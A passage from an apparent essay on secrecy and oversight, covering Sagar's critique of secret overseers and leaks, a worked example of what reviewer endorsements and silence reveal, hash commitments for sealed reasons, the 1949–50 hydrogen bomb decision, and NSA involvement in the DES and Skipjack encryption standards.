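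Bostrom's typology lists harms that information can cause, whether or not they justify secrecy. It includes the "embarrassment hazard", in which true information damages somebody's reputation. A company that hides a careless safety test protects itself from this hazard. Deeks notes that the American executive order on classified information forbids officials to keep documents secret to prevent embarrassment or conceal violations of law. Calling information hazardous is therefore an incomplete justification for secrecy unless the decision-maker also says whom the information would harm.

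### The overseers are secret too

Rahul Sagar, a political theorist, doubts that any of these arrangements gives citizens good reason to trust. Elections, public opinion and public debate all need information, and secrecy lets officials win arguments with evidence that nobody else can see. Sagar cites Alberto Gonzales, attorney general under George W. Bush, who said that warrantless surveillance had been "extremely helpful in protecting America" but that he could not give examples because the programme was secret. Citizens could not weigh this evidence, but they also could not consistently ignore it, because they had accepted that a government must keep some evidence secret.

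Citizens can demand more openness, but only someone who knows a secret can estimate the harm of revealing it, and the law leaves that estimate to the executive. Sagar compares this to asking a suspect to provide the evidence. He thinks Gutmann and Thompson's rule has the same flaw, because explaining why a secret is necessary can do harm, and the executive estimates that harm too. Citizens who insist on an explanation may get one too general to be useful. For half a century the American government would not publish even the total budget of its intelligence agencies. William Colby, a former CIA director, argued that publishing the total would start a debate about why it had changed, and that the debate would soon reach the details.

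Citizens could instead let legislators and judges examine the secrets for them. But these overseers see mostly what the executive shows them. Most members of the Senate's intelligence committee learned of the warrantless surveillance only after the press reported it. American judges may examine classified documents for themselves, but they have usually deferred to officials, reasoning that intelligence chiefs, unlike judges, know "the whole picture."

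Sagar concedes that better institutions could ease these problems. Legislators and judges in Germany, Norway and Canada see more than their American counterparts. His deeper objection applies even to overseers who see everything. A secret committee cannot let its members publish whatever they like, so it must decide by some rule, such as a majority vote. A majority from the president's party may cover up for the president, while one from the other party may use its access to embarrass the government. Because the committee itself works in secret, citizens cannot tell whether either has happened.

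This objection also applies to an independent regulator. Sagar thinks people can judge whether a regulator is disinterested when the facts are public, but have to assume it when the facts are secret. He admits that some secret overseers may do their job very well, but says citizens will not know which ones. His later book, as quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, also refers to the executive's "stranglehold over the flow of national security information".

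Citizens might also wait until secrecy is no longer needed. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that every secret eventually reaches that point, and that a public inquiry can then find out what happened. Sagar replies that nobody can fix the date in advance, so the executive decides when that is. Officials can also destroy the evidence, as some did during the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran. Their successors may have their own reasons to keep the files closed. Shortly before Reagan's papers were due for release, George W. Bush issued an order that let a sitting president withhold the papers of earlier ones. Historians expected Reagan's papers to mention members of Bush's own administration.

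Even a perfect inquiry may come too late. It can punish the people who released a pathogen, but it cannot recall the pathogen.

### Leaks as the backstop

In the cases that Sagar discusses, including the surveillance programme and the CIA's secret transfers of prisoners, the public learned the facts through leaks to newspapers. He calls this "circumvention", and unlike the other checks, it does not depend on the executive acting in good faith.

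But readers cannot question an anonymous source, so they have to trust the leaker and the reporter instead of the official. Judith Miller of the *New York Times* relied on anonymous sources for reports about Iraqi weapons that helped make the case for war, and investigators never found the weapons. Rival journalists then exposed how she had used her sources, which gives Sagar some comfort, but nobody elected the sources or the reporters. A government also cannot easily make leaking legal, because it would then be authorising some people to reveal what it had authorised others to hide. Sagar also rejects the comparison with civil disobedience, because people who break a law in protest accept the penalty themselves, whereas a leaker may put everyone else at risk.

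Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), which grew out of this argument, sets conditions for a justified leak. Aftergood (2014) quotes them in a review of the book. The leak must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety, and be as limited as possible. The leaker must also act openly, except when the wrongdoing is gross. Sagar calls this conclusion "bitter medicine". He expects a battle of leaks and counterleaks in which the public can never be sure whom to believe, but he thinks suppressing leaks would be worse.

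Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, applied the conditions to Edward Snowden, the contractor who revealed mass collection of telephone records in 2013. Snowden seemed to meet most of them, though people disputed the danger to public safety and whether he had taken more than he needed. He also fled prosecution. The conditions do not address this, but Aftergood found it more troubling than the broken promise of confidentiality.

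The conditions for a justified leak fit dangerous technology poorly. A committee that honestly misjudges the danger of an experiment has not abused its authority, so a leak would not be justified, even if the mistake could kill a great many people. The clear and convincing evidence a leaker needs may also be the data that would let someone repeat the experiment.

It is also unclear how much control officials have over leaks. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), Pozen argued that senior American officials tolerate many leaks because they benefit from them. Sagar (2013) replied that officials have been largely unable to stop leaks because of legal, technical and political limits that are easy to underestimate. If Pozen is right, leaks are least effective as a backstop when the secret would embarrass senior officials. In his earlier article, Pozen had called leaks too unreliable, partial and late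 to replace disclosure rules.

### Replies to Sagar

Sagar doubts that one part of the executive has any incentive to correct another's secrecy. Aftergood thinks Sagar gives up on official reviewers too soon. Between 1996 and 2012, an appeals panel of executive officials completely overturned an agency's decision to keep information classified in 27 percent of the cases it reviewed, and partly overturned it in another 41 percent. This is strong evidence that reviewers can disagree with their colleagues, but weaker evidence about deep secrets, because the panel mostly hears appeals over documents that somebody already knew to ask for.

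Aftergood gives other counterexamples. Hazel O'Leary, energy secretary in the 1990s, disclosed decades of secrets about the American nuclear weapons complex, though no leak forced her to. Congress ordered an independent review of the records on President Kennedy's assassination, which released millions of pages, often over the agencies' objections. Congress also overturned the long-standing barriers to publishing the intelligence budget, which Colby had said would lead straight to disclosure of the details. Aftergood readily acknowledges that such openness isn't normal, but these cases show that the executive's estimate of harm need not be final.

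Overseers are also less dependent when the executive needs something from them. Deeks (2020), in *Secrecy Surrogates*, describes outsiders who can challenge the executive without revealing its secrets. They have this power because the executive cannot act without their help, and they lose it when that need ends. Similarly, a laboratory that must approve a company's product before customers will buy it can insist on seeing the raw data, while a consultant whom the company can easily replace has to accept a summary.

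In *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, Bruno (2017) argues that mandatory disclosure is rarely enough and proposes adversarial practices for challenging unjustified secrecy. For example, someone with access to the secret might be assigned to argue for its release. That would not satisfy Sagar, since the public could not see how hard that person argued, but it would make quiet agreement among the overseers less likely.

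The most promising reply is that a review can inform citizens even when they don't fully trust the reviewer. Sagar asks for a good and sufficient reason to trust a secret overseer, and he is right that citizens will seldom have one. But if a reviewer is even somewhat more likely to endorse a good decision than a bad one, an endorsement should make people somewhat more confident in the decision.

### What an endorsement is worth, and what silence is worth

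The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a company makes 100 secret decisions, 80 of them sound. An outsider who knows nothing else should give each decision a 0.8 probability of being sound. An outside reviewer endorses 90 percent of the sound decisions and 30 percent of the unsound ones. The company can block criticism, so the public sees either an endorsement or nothing.

The reviewer endorses 72 of the 80 sound decisions (90 percent) and 6 of the 20 unsound ones (30 percent). Since 72 of the 78 endorsed decisions are sound, a published endorsement raises the probability that a decision is sound from 0.8 to about 0.92.

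The meaning of silence depends on whether the public knew that a review was under way. If the company announced every review in advance, silence can only mean that the reviewer did not endorse the decision, so the public can infer that the reviewer had objections even though it cannot read them. This happens with 8 sound decisions and 14 unsound ones, so the probability that the decision is sound falls to 8/22, or about 0.36.

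Now suppose that the company does not announce its reviews, and that half of its decisions get one, regardless of whether they are sound. If the public then hears nothing about a decision, that may be only because nobody reviewed it.

| Decisions on which the public hears nothing | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| No review took place | 40 | 10 |
| The company blocked a critical review | 4 | 7 |
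| Total | 44 | 17 |

The probability that a decision is sound is now 44/61, or about 0.72. Blocking criticism lowers the public's confidence by 0.08, compared with 0.44 after an announcement. The company can therefore suppress a damning report with little loss of confidence, because the public cannot distinguish the seven bad decisions from the fifty that nobody reviewed.

A decision-maker that wants the public to believe its reviewers should announce each review before it begins, name the reviewer and say when the report is due. This also gives it a reason not to use its power to block the report. When reviews are announced, 8 of the 80 sound decisions attract criticism, and a company that suppressed the criticism would look worse than it deserved. It might do better to publish the criticism and answer it.

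If reviews are unannounced, a company can also hire several reviewers and publish only the most favourable report. Suppose it secretly hires five whose errors are independent, and each has a 30 percent chance of endorsing an unsound decision. The chance that at least one endorses such a decision is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. Almost every sound decision will get an endorsement too. A reader who sees one favourable report and assumes there was only one reviewer will put the probability that the decision is sound at 0.92, when it should be about 0.83.

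The reviewer's independence also matters, because a reviewer who fears losing the next contract will probably approve more unsound decisions. The next table therefore varies only the share of unsound decisions that the reviewer approves.

| Reviewer | Share of unsound decisions endorsed | Probability after an endorsement | After silence, review announced | After silence, reviews unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
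| Very independent | 5% | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| As above | 30% | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Heavily dependent | 80% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Rubber stamp | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A rubber-stamp reviewer approves good and bad decisions equally often, so its reports should not change anyone's mind, however much secret evidence it has read. Announcing its reviews does not help.

Sagar's objection is that the public does not know which row applies. This weakens an endorsement without making it worthless. If people think the reviewer is equally likely to be the one who endorses 30 percent of unsound decisions or the rubber stamp, they should expect it to endorse 60 percent of them. An endorsement then raises the probability that a decision is sound to 72/84, or about 0.86. People can reduce their uncertainty by finding out who pays the reviewer and how often it has published criticism. The American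 appeals panel is plainly not a rubber stamp, since it overturned classification at least partly in 68 percent of its cases.

These calculations don't show how much confidence is enough. A 0.92 probability of being sound leaves a 0.08 probability of being unsound, which might be acceptable for a delayed product launch but alarming for an experiment that could start a pandemic.

### Committing to an explanation before revealing it

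A company can also make it hard to rewrite its reasons later without detection. It can do this with a hash function, a procedure from cryptography that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. With a good modern function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same string. The AI company would use the function as follows.

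1. It writes a memo that sets out its decision, its reasons, the evidence and any dissent.
2. It generates a long random number and adds it to the end of the memo.
3. It runs the whole text through the hash function and publishes the resulting string, called a hash, somewhere it cannot later alter, such as a newspaper.
4. It stores the memo and the number without changing a character.
5. When the danger has passed, it publishes both. Anyone can run them through the same function and check that the result matches the string in the newspaper.

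The random number stops people from guessing the memo. Without it, an attacker who suspected that the memo was a standard sentence followed by a pump manufacturer's name could run the function on that sentence with each manufacturer's name until one result matched. If the number is secret and long enough, there are too many possibilities to try.

A match proves that the text existed when the company published the hash and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove that the text is true or complete, because a hash can be computed from any text. If the company left an engineer's warning out of the memo in March, the memo will still match the hash in September.

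The company could also cheat by writing two memos, one that calls the model too dangerous to release and one that calls it safe, publishing a hash of each, and later revealing only the memo that made it look wiser. It could not do this if it had to enter one numbered hash per decision in a public register and eventually reveal every memo. People could then treat a missing memo as they would treat silence after an announced review. A court or an outside reviewer could also hold a copy of the memo and the number, with instructions to publish them on a fixed date, in case the company refused to reveal anything.

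Reviewers can use the same method. A reviewer who publishes a hash of the report before the company reads it can later prove what the original report contained, if the contract allows the original to be released. This would reveal any softening the company had demanded.

A hash reveals none of the memo's contents, but outsiders can infer from its publication that the company has made a decision worth recording. If even that would be an attention hazard, the company could publish a hash every Friday, with most of the memos recording only that nothing had happened.

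## The decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

In late 1949, a small group of American officials and scientists argued in secret over whether to build the hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. On 31 January 1950, President Harry Truman announced that the work would go on. The scientists who advised the government on atomic weapons had opposed an all-out effort, but the public could not read their report until 1974.

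The argument began after the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. An American aircraft over the North Pacific picked up the debris. According to *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (Wellerstein, 2021), Truman at first wanted to keep the discovery secret to avoid a panic. His advisers persuaded him that the Soviets would probably announce the test anyway, and he issued a short statement on 23 September. One of those advisers was David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear weapons programme.

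An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. The proposed hydrogen bomb, or "Super", would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, called for an effort on the scale of the one that produced the first atomic bomb. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez were lobbying for the same thing, with the support of Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

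### What the advisers opposed

The Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory during the war. Eight members met in Washington at the end of October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of the bomb but could not conclude that the country should hold back.

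The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Critics had accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical difficulties to support his moral objections. The physicist Herbert York, a former weapons designer, reviewed the declassified report in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) and replied that the forecast could hardly have been more positive.

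The committee objected to the Super on technical grounds. The bomb would almost certainly need tritium, a form of hydrogen that reactors would have to make in place of material for atomic bombs. Only exploding a Super could show whether a design worked. The committee was also unsure whether the Super would destroy a given area more cheaply than atomic bombs.

In December, one member, Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech, compared the Super with the atomic bombs that could be made in its place. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes his reasoning. The area a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a Super with 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb would destroy only about 100 times the area. Few targets are that large, and DuBridge thought that 30 atomic bombs would do as much damage to any realistic one. Each Super would use the fissionable material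 of four atomic bombs, and making its tritium would take reactor time that could have produced four more. The country would therefore give up eight atomic bombs for a weapon that did as much damage as 30. After allowing for the extra time and effort, DuBridge estimated that the Super would destroy only two or three times as much area as atomic bombs made with the same resources.

The moral objection was that the Super's power had no limit, since its makers could always add more deuterium, which was cheap. Smaller versions were possible but offered no economic advantage over atomic bombs. The committee concluded that nobody could use such a weapon only against military targets, and that using it would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb did.

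All eight members agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong at that moment, but they disagreed about how firmly to renounce the bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, argued in a majority annex that the United States should never build it. They said that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its stock of atomic bombs. In a minority annex, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to make renunciation conditional on a pledge by other nations. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

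McMahon wrote to Truman that he saw no moral difference between one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that did the same. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks atomic bombs are acceptable and the Super is uniquely wicked. DuBridge avoided this objection by making a weaker claim, asking why the country should make its moral position worse if it was already bad.

The committee supported other work on nuclear weapons. It asked for more fissionable material, atomic bombs suited to the battlefield, and tests of a "booster", which uses a little fusion to make an atomic bomb more efficient.

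The committee's members also wanted the public to know that the government was considering the bomb. Early in the discussion, Conant asked whether the government could declassify this fact. Lilienthal answered that the president could announce it, but privately doubted that he would. The committee recommended declassifying enough for a public statement of policy. The statement would identify deuterium as the main source of energy, describe the destruction the bomb would cause, and explain that nobody could explore the weapon without building and exploding it. It would also say that the bomb had no known peaceful use, but would omit the method of ignition and the role of tritium.

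This would have disclosed the decision, the reasons for it and some of the evidence, while withholding the technical content most useful to a rival. But the public would have learned of the policy only after the government had chosen it.

### How far the advisers were outsiders

Congress created the General Advisory Committee in 1946 to advise the Atomic Energy Commission on "scientific and technical matters" (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952, *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*). Its members were outsiders only in that they were not commissioners and could not make the decision. The president had appointed them, they worked with secret information, and the government decided whether anyone else could read what they wrote.

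The committee's members also had a stake in the subject. All of them had led major wartime projects, and several sat on other government committees, so they had more influence than this one advisory post gave them. Hartley Rowe, an engineer, had worked under Oppenheimer at Los Alamos. Since 1947 the committee had endorsed slow research on the Super, so it was partly reviewing a programme it had helped to shape. The atomic weapons it favoured competed with the Super for reactor time. Conant wanted larger conventional forces and feared that politicians would treat the new bomb as a substitute for them.

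These ties do not explain the verdict very well, because several members changed their minds within days. On 21 October, Oppenheimer had written that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon. Fermi and Rabi spoke in favour of going ahead on the Saturday of the meeting, but signed the minority annex on the Sunday. Conant seems to have been the main influence, so the eight members who signed the report did not all reach their judgments independently. Oppenheimer later suggested to the political scientist Warner Schilling that going along with Conant had been a mistake.

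The advocates also had a stake in the decision. Lawrence was promoting his own plan for a large reactor to supply the neutrons needed to make tritium, and Teller had been pursuing the hydrogen bomb since the war.

When the Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, one of the charges was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Gordon Gray, the chairman of the hearing board, set that charge aside, but he still held that advisers on such matters should be genuinely convinced that the country needed the strongest possible offensive forces. That standard would have excluded most of the 1949 committee from advising on the question it was asked.

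### The commissioners and the senator

On 9 November the commissioners sent Truman a memorandum, which the State Department later printed in Foreign Relations of the United States. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth recommended against developing the Super at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to build the bomb and say so publicly.

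However, all five told Truman that public discussion was "inescapable", necessary and desirable. They thought a general discussion would not give away secrets, because the principles of the bomb and its likely power were so well known. They warned that if the president did not state the essential facts himself, the public would have to rely on leaks and conjecture.

By then, Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, a member of the Joint Committee, had leaked the secret on television. On 1 November he appeared on *Court of Current Issues* in a debate about whether there was too much secrecy in the atomic programme, and argued that there was not. He complained that scientists had a passion for telling everything they knew. As an example of what they wanted to reveal, he said they were trying to make a "superbomb" with a thousand times the effect of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Wellerstein, who has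 read the transcript, thinks Johnson was rambling to win an argument and had not planned the leak.

Few people noticed until 18 November, when the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page. Truman was furious. He barred government employees and scientific advisers from speaking publicly about the bomb, and appointed a committee of three to advise him: Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson.

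### A debate without the advisers

Journalists and politicians continued to discuss the bomb publicly. In January the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop wrote about the secret deliberations, as did James Reston of the *New York Times*. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* reports that Senator Tom Connally, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, publicly supported the bomb on 29 January. The chemist Harold Urey, who was free to speak because he held no advisory post, warned that if the Soviets alone had the weapon, they would probably demand surrender. The physicist Arthur Compton also favoured the bomb, but wanted a full public discussion first.

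Truman's order therefore affected the two sides unequally. It silenced officials on both sides, but senators and private citizens could still argue for the Super. The strongest technical objections were in a secret report, and the government advisers who wrote it obeyed the order. A leak can inform the public when officials hide too much, but this one revealed that the bomb was possible without revealing why those advisers opposed it.

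Some opponents of the bomb did not want a public debate. The physicist Hans Bethe feared that a debate would push the Soviets into an arms race. The physicist Leo Szilard thought Americans could not judge the bomb sensibly until their government had made the Soviets a generous peace offer.

### Seven minutes with the president

The committee of three met only twice. Acheson also talked to Oppenheimer and Conant, but could not see how the United States would persuade a "paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On 13 January the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it would be intolerable if the Soviet Union had the weapon and the United States did not. Truman found this persuasive. By the end of the month, Smyth and Pike were wavering, which left Lilienthal as the only commissioner still firmly opposed.

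On 31 January the three men took their recommendation to Truman and came out seven minutes later with his approval. There are two accounts of his reasoning. Acheson's assistant for atomic energy recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and said there was no choice. According to Lilienthal's diary, Truman complained that they could have re-examined the matter quietly if Senator Johnson had not spoken, and said people were now so excited that he had to go ahead.

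Wellerstein takes the diary as evidence that the leak forced Truman to act. The leak probably made him decide sooner, because he wanted to act before public pressure grew. It is less likely to have changed what he decided, since the Joint Chiefs' paper had already convinced him.

Truman announced that day that, on his orders, the Commission would "continue its work" on atomic weapons of every kind, the hydrogen bomb among them (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). The word "continue" made a major decision sound routine. The decision was also incomplete, and Schilling (1961) aptly subtitled *The H-Bomb Decision* "How to Decide Without Actually Choosing". Truman had approved work to find out whether the bomb was feasible but had not yet ordered its production.

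Truman did not announce all of his orders. He secretly directed the Commission not to release any more official information about the bomb without his approval, and he also commissioned a broad review of American strategy. On 10 March, before anyone knew whether the bomb would work, he secretly approved preparations for production, a larger commitment than the one he had publicly acknowledged in January.

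When Lilienthal told the General Advisory Committee the news, he found the meeting "like a funeral party", especially once he explained that the members still could not speak publicly. Some asked whether they should resign, and he urged them to stay.

### Did secrecy make the decision worse?

McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, made a strong case in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that one option never reached Truman: a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the two options before him, building the bomb or renouncing it alone. But he argued that Fermi and Rabi's proposal could have become a test ban, which the United States could have monitored from outside Soviet territory, just as it had detected the August explosion. Both countries could have continued theoretical work under the ban.

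There is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to develop the idea, and the staff of the committee of three never studied it. Bundy blames this partly on secrecy. Scientists who respected the secrecy rules left the lobbying to supporters of the bomb. Truman wanted to stay ahead of public debate, so he needed an answer in January, whether or not the staff work was ready. Even George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had.

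That February, Oppenheimer argued more broadly on national television that the facts the public needed to understand the policy were of little use to an enemy. The commissioners' unanimous memorandum supports his argument, since Strauss and Dean had signed it too. So does a March cable from Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, who was struggling to recruit theorists for the Super. He wanted the Commission to publish the real state of the work and thought this would tell Stalin very little he did not already know or suspect.

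Still, a wider debate might well have produced the same decision. Many members of the House of Representatives cheered the announcement. In a poll taken around the same time, 73 percent favoured trying to build the bomb and 18 percent opposed it. Truman's critics in Congress already accused his administration of weakness towards communism, and few politicians would have wanted to defend letting the Soviet Union alone have the world's most powerful weapon. Galison and Bernstein call the decision "virtually inevitable", given Truman's inclinations, his concern about public and congressional opinion, and his respect for Acheson.

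But the same poll found the country almost evenly divided over whether to seek an agreement with the Soviets first. In March, after scientists had begun to argue their case publicly, 68 percent wanted to try for international control before going ahead and 23 percent did not, despite the news in February that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. The polls cannot show that the scientists caused the change, and most respondents expected negotiations to fail. Still, the results suggest that a public debate could have won some support for Fermi and Rabi's option, even if it would not have persuaded Americans to renounce the bomb unconditionally.

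### Would the Soviet Union have held back?

Over lunch during the October meeting, Oppenheimer told Alvarez that the Soviets would build the bomb if the United States did, but not otherwise. Bundy notes that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for hoping that the Soviets would refrain.

Later Soviet evidence makes the argument that American restraint could have prevented a Soviet hydrogen bomb look very weak. Soviet leaders needed no persuasion to build the bomb, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*. Andrei Sakharov, one of the bomb's main designers, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. Declassified documents show how closely Fuchs was connected with the hydrogen bomb. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* describes how Soviet leaders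 set two groups to work on separate designs. Goncharov (1996), in *Thermonuclear milestones*, writes that espionage helped early Soviet theory but that Soviet scientists arrived at many important ideas independently.

York thought that the United States could have held back safely even if the Soviets did not. He compared what happened with two alternatives in which the United States started a crash programme only after the Soviet test of August 1953. The bomb in that test used some fusion but was not a true Super, and it was probably less powerful than a 500-kiloton fission bomb that the Americans had tested in 1952.

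| York's scenario | First American Super | First Soviet Super |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| Worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the alternative York considers most probable, the Soviets take longer because no American test has shown them that a much better design exists. Goncharov, who joined the Soviet project in 1952, credits its scientists with overcoming a four-year American head start by 1955, which makes a long delay harder to assume. But York's conclusion does not depend on a long delay. Even in his worst case, the two countries test a Super within months of each other, and turning a prototype into a usable arsenal takes years. During those years the United States would have had its large stock of atomic bombs.

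Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought it politically unrealistic, because a president who had renounced the bomb and then watched the Soviets test one would have suffered terrible political damage, whatever the military balance. AI developers who consider slowing training while rivals continue have a similar worry.

The Soviet evidence does not show whether Stalin would have accepted a mutual test ban. He clearly wanted the bomb, and his government had repeatedly rejected American plans for international control. But those plans, unlike a test ban, required inspectors on Soviet territory. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have agreed, and the odds were probably poor. The United States would have lost little by trying, though, because its theorists could have kept working during the talks, and they did not find a workable design until 1951.

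## Secret design choices in American encryption standards, 1975–2026

Almost everyone relies on encryption, and the National Security Agency (NSA) has helped write American encryption standards since the 1970s. The agency has a conflict of interest because it protects the government's communications and also breaks into other people's. When it declines to explain a design choice, it may be hiding a strength that a foreign government could copy or a weakness that it means to exploit, and outsiders can't tell which from its silence.

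Critics suspected a hidden weakness in four designs that the NSA supplied or helped shape, and they were almost certainly right about one.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 and again in 1974, the National Bureau of Standards invited proposals for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. A cipher is a procedure for scrambling messages so that only someone with the right key, a string of binary digits (bits), can read them. The Bureau chose a cipher from IBM after consulting the NSA, published the full procedure in 1975, and adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

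Critics had two complaints. The first was that the key was only 56 bits long, less than half the length of the key in an earlier IBM cipher. A brute-force attack, which tries every possible key, would have to try about 72 quadrillion of them, and each extra bit would have doubled that number. The second complaint concerned the S-boxes, eight tables that the cipher uses to replace one group of bits with another. The numbers in the tables were public, but nobody would fully explain why IBM had chosen them. Critics feared that the NSA had used the tables to build in a "trapdoor", a shortcut that only the agency knew.

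The Bureau held two workshops on these concerns. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) describes the disagreement at the first workshop, in August 1976. Bureau officials said a brute-force attack would take 17,000 years on their existing machines. Most participants thought someone could build a special machine for $10 million to $12 million that would finish in six months to ten years. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

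The second workshop examined the cipher's mathematics and found it sound. But participants complained that they could not assess it fully because IBM would not share all its design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA's tests had found something sensitive and that the agency had asked IBM not to discuss it publicly. This reply made the secret a shallow one, meaning that outsiders knew it existed.

The Senate committee began an inquiry in late 1977, when the standard was already in force. Its staff interviewed people from the NSA, the Bureau, IBM and other organisations, and read more than 200 pages of documents. The study was classified, but in April 1978 the committee published a summary about four pages long. It concluded that the NSA "did not tamper with the design of the algorithm in any way". The agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had "indirectly assisted" with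 the S-boxes. The committee declined to settle the scientific argument about brute force, but reported that most of the scientists it consulted thought the cipher would be secure enough for at least five to ten years.

Readers could check very little of this. They could tell that the committee had misdated the second workshop to September 1977, because a public report by Branstad, Gait and Katzke put it in September 1976. They could also consider the committee's remark that the NSA had recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds. The NSA is unlikely to have done this if it knew of an ordinary weakness, though it might have if the weakness was a trapdoor that it believed nobody else could ever use.

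Outsiders learned the reason for the tables more than a decade later. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, an attack that encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference between them and tracks how that difference changes as the cipher runs. DES resisted the attack surprisingly well, and changing its tables, known as S-boxes, usually made it much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the cipher at IBM, confirmed that the team had known of the attack in 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. IBM had kept quiet after talking to the NSA, because explaining the design would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers.

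The committee was right about the tables, and the NSA had a better reason for secrecy than its critics had supposed. The committee's account of the key looks less accurate. According to an internal NSA history that the agency later declassified, the NSA had wanted a key of only 48 bits, and 56 was a compromise, so "convinced" is a generous word for what happened. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The five-to-ten-year forecast had been correct, but people used the cipher for much longer.

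The critics were therefore right about the number of keys, which they could work out without classified information, but wrong about the feature that they could not get explained.

### Skipjack and the Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device that would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen. It used a system called key escrow. Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that each encrypted communication began with a copy of its own key, encrypted with a key known to the government. The chip put this copy in a block of data called the law enforcement access field, or LEAF.

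The NSA designed Skipjack, the cipher inside the chip, and this time kept the whole procedure secret. To reassure the public, the president promised to show the details to respected outside experts, who would report publicly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as the Bureau was now called, invited 11 people. *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (Gomes, 1993) reported that they had to obtain a security clearance and agree to publish their findings without revealing the details of how the cipher worked. Six of the 11 declined.

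The five who accepted were outsiders, but few people would call them all disinterested. David Maher worked for AT&T on a telephone that used the chip. Ernest Brickell worked at Sandia, a government nuclear weapons laboratory. Stephen Kent already knew some of the NSA's classified ciphers. Walter Tuchman had led IBM's work on DES, and Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, became a prominent defender of the Clipper plan. Their backgrounds also qualified them very well for the job, and it is hard to see how the government could have found five experts without such ties.

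The reviewers of the Skipjack cipher had excellent access. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) say in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* that its designer took them through the complete cipher, the reason for each feature and the history of the design. The head of the NSA team that had tried to break Skipjack described the results. Denning then worked at the NSA on further tests, including some suggested by Martin Hellman of Stanford University, one of the fiercest critics of the short DES key.

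The five reviewers first met on 21 June and published their report on 28 July. They acknowledged that a full evaluation would take many years, so they mostly reviewed the NSA's own evaluation. The agency told them that dozens of people had tried to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year. The reviewers also ran their own tests for statistical patterns and for keys that weakened the cipher, using an NSA supercomputer and help from NSA staff. They checked its resistance to differential cryptanalysis, which was public knowledge by then.

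The reviewers found no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack by brute force in the next 30 to 40 years, and no significant risk of a shortcut. They also concluded that the cipher's strength did not depend on keeping it secret. They explained why the government still wanted secrecy, so readers could judge its reasons. Anyone who knew the cipher could build compatible devices that left out police access, and the design would reveal techniques from the government's classified ciphers.

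Readers could also check the brute-force forecast, because the reviewers showed their calculation. Skipjack's key was 80 bits long, 24 more than the DES key, so a brute-force attack would take 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as much work. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, the cost of breaking Skipjack would fall to the 1993 cost of breaking DES in 24 × 1.5 = 36 years.

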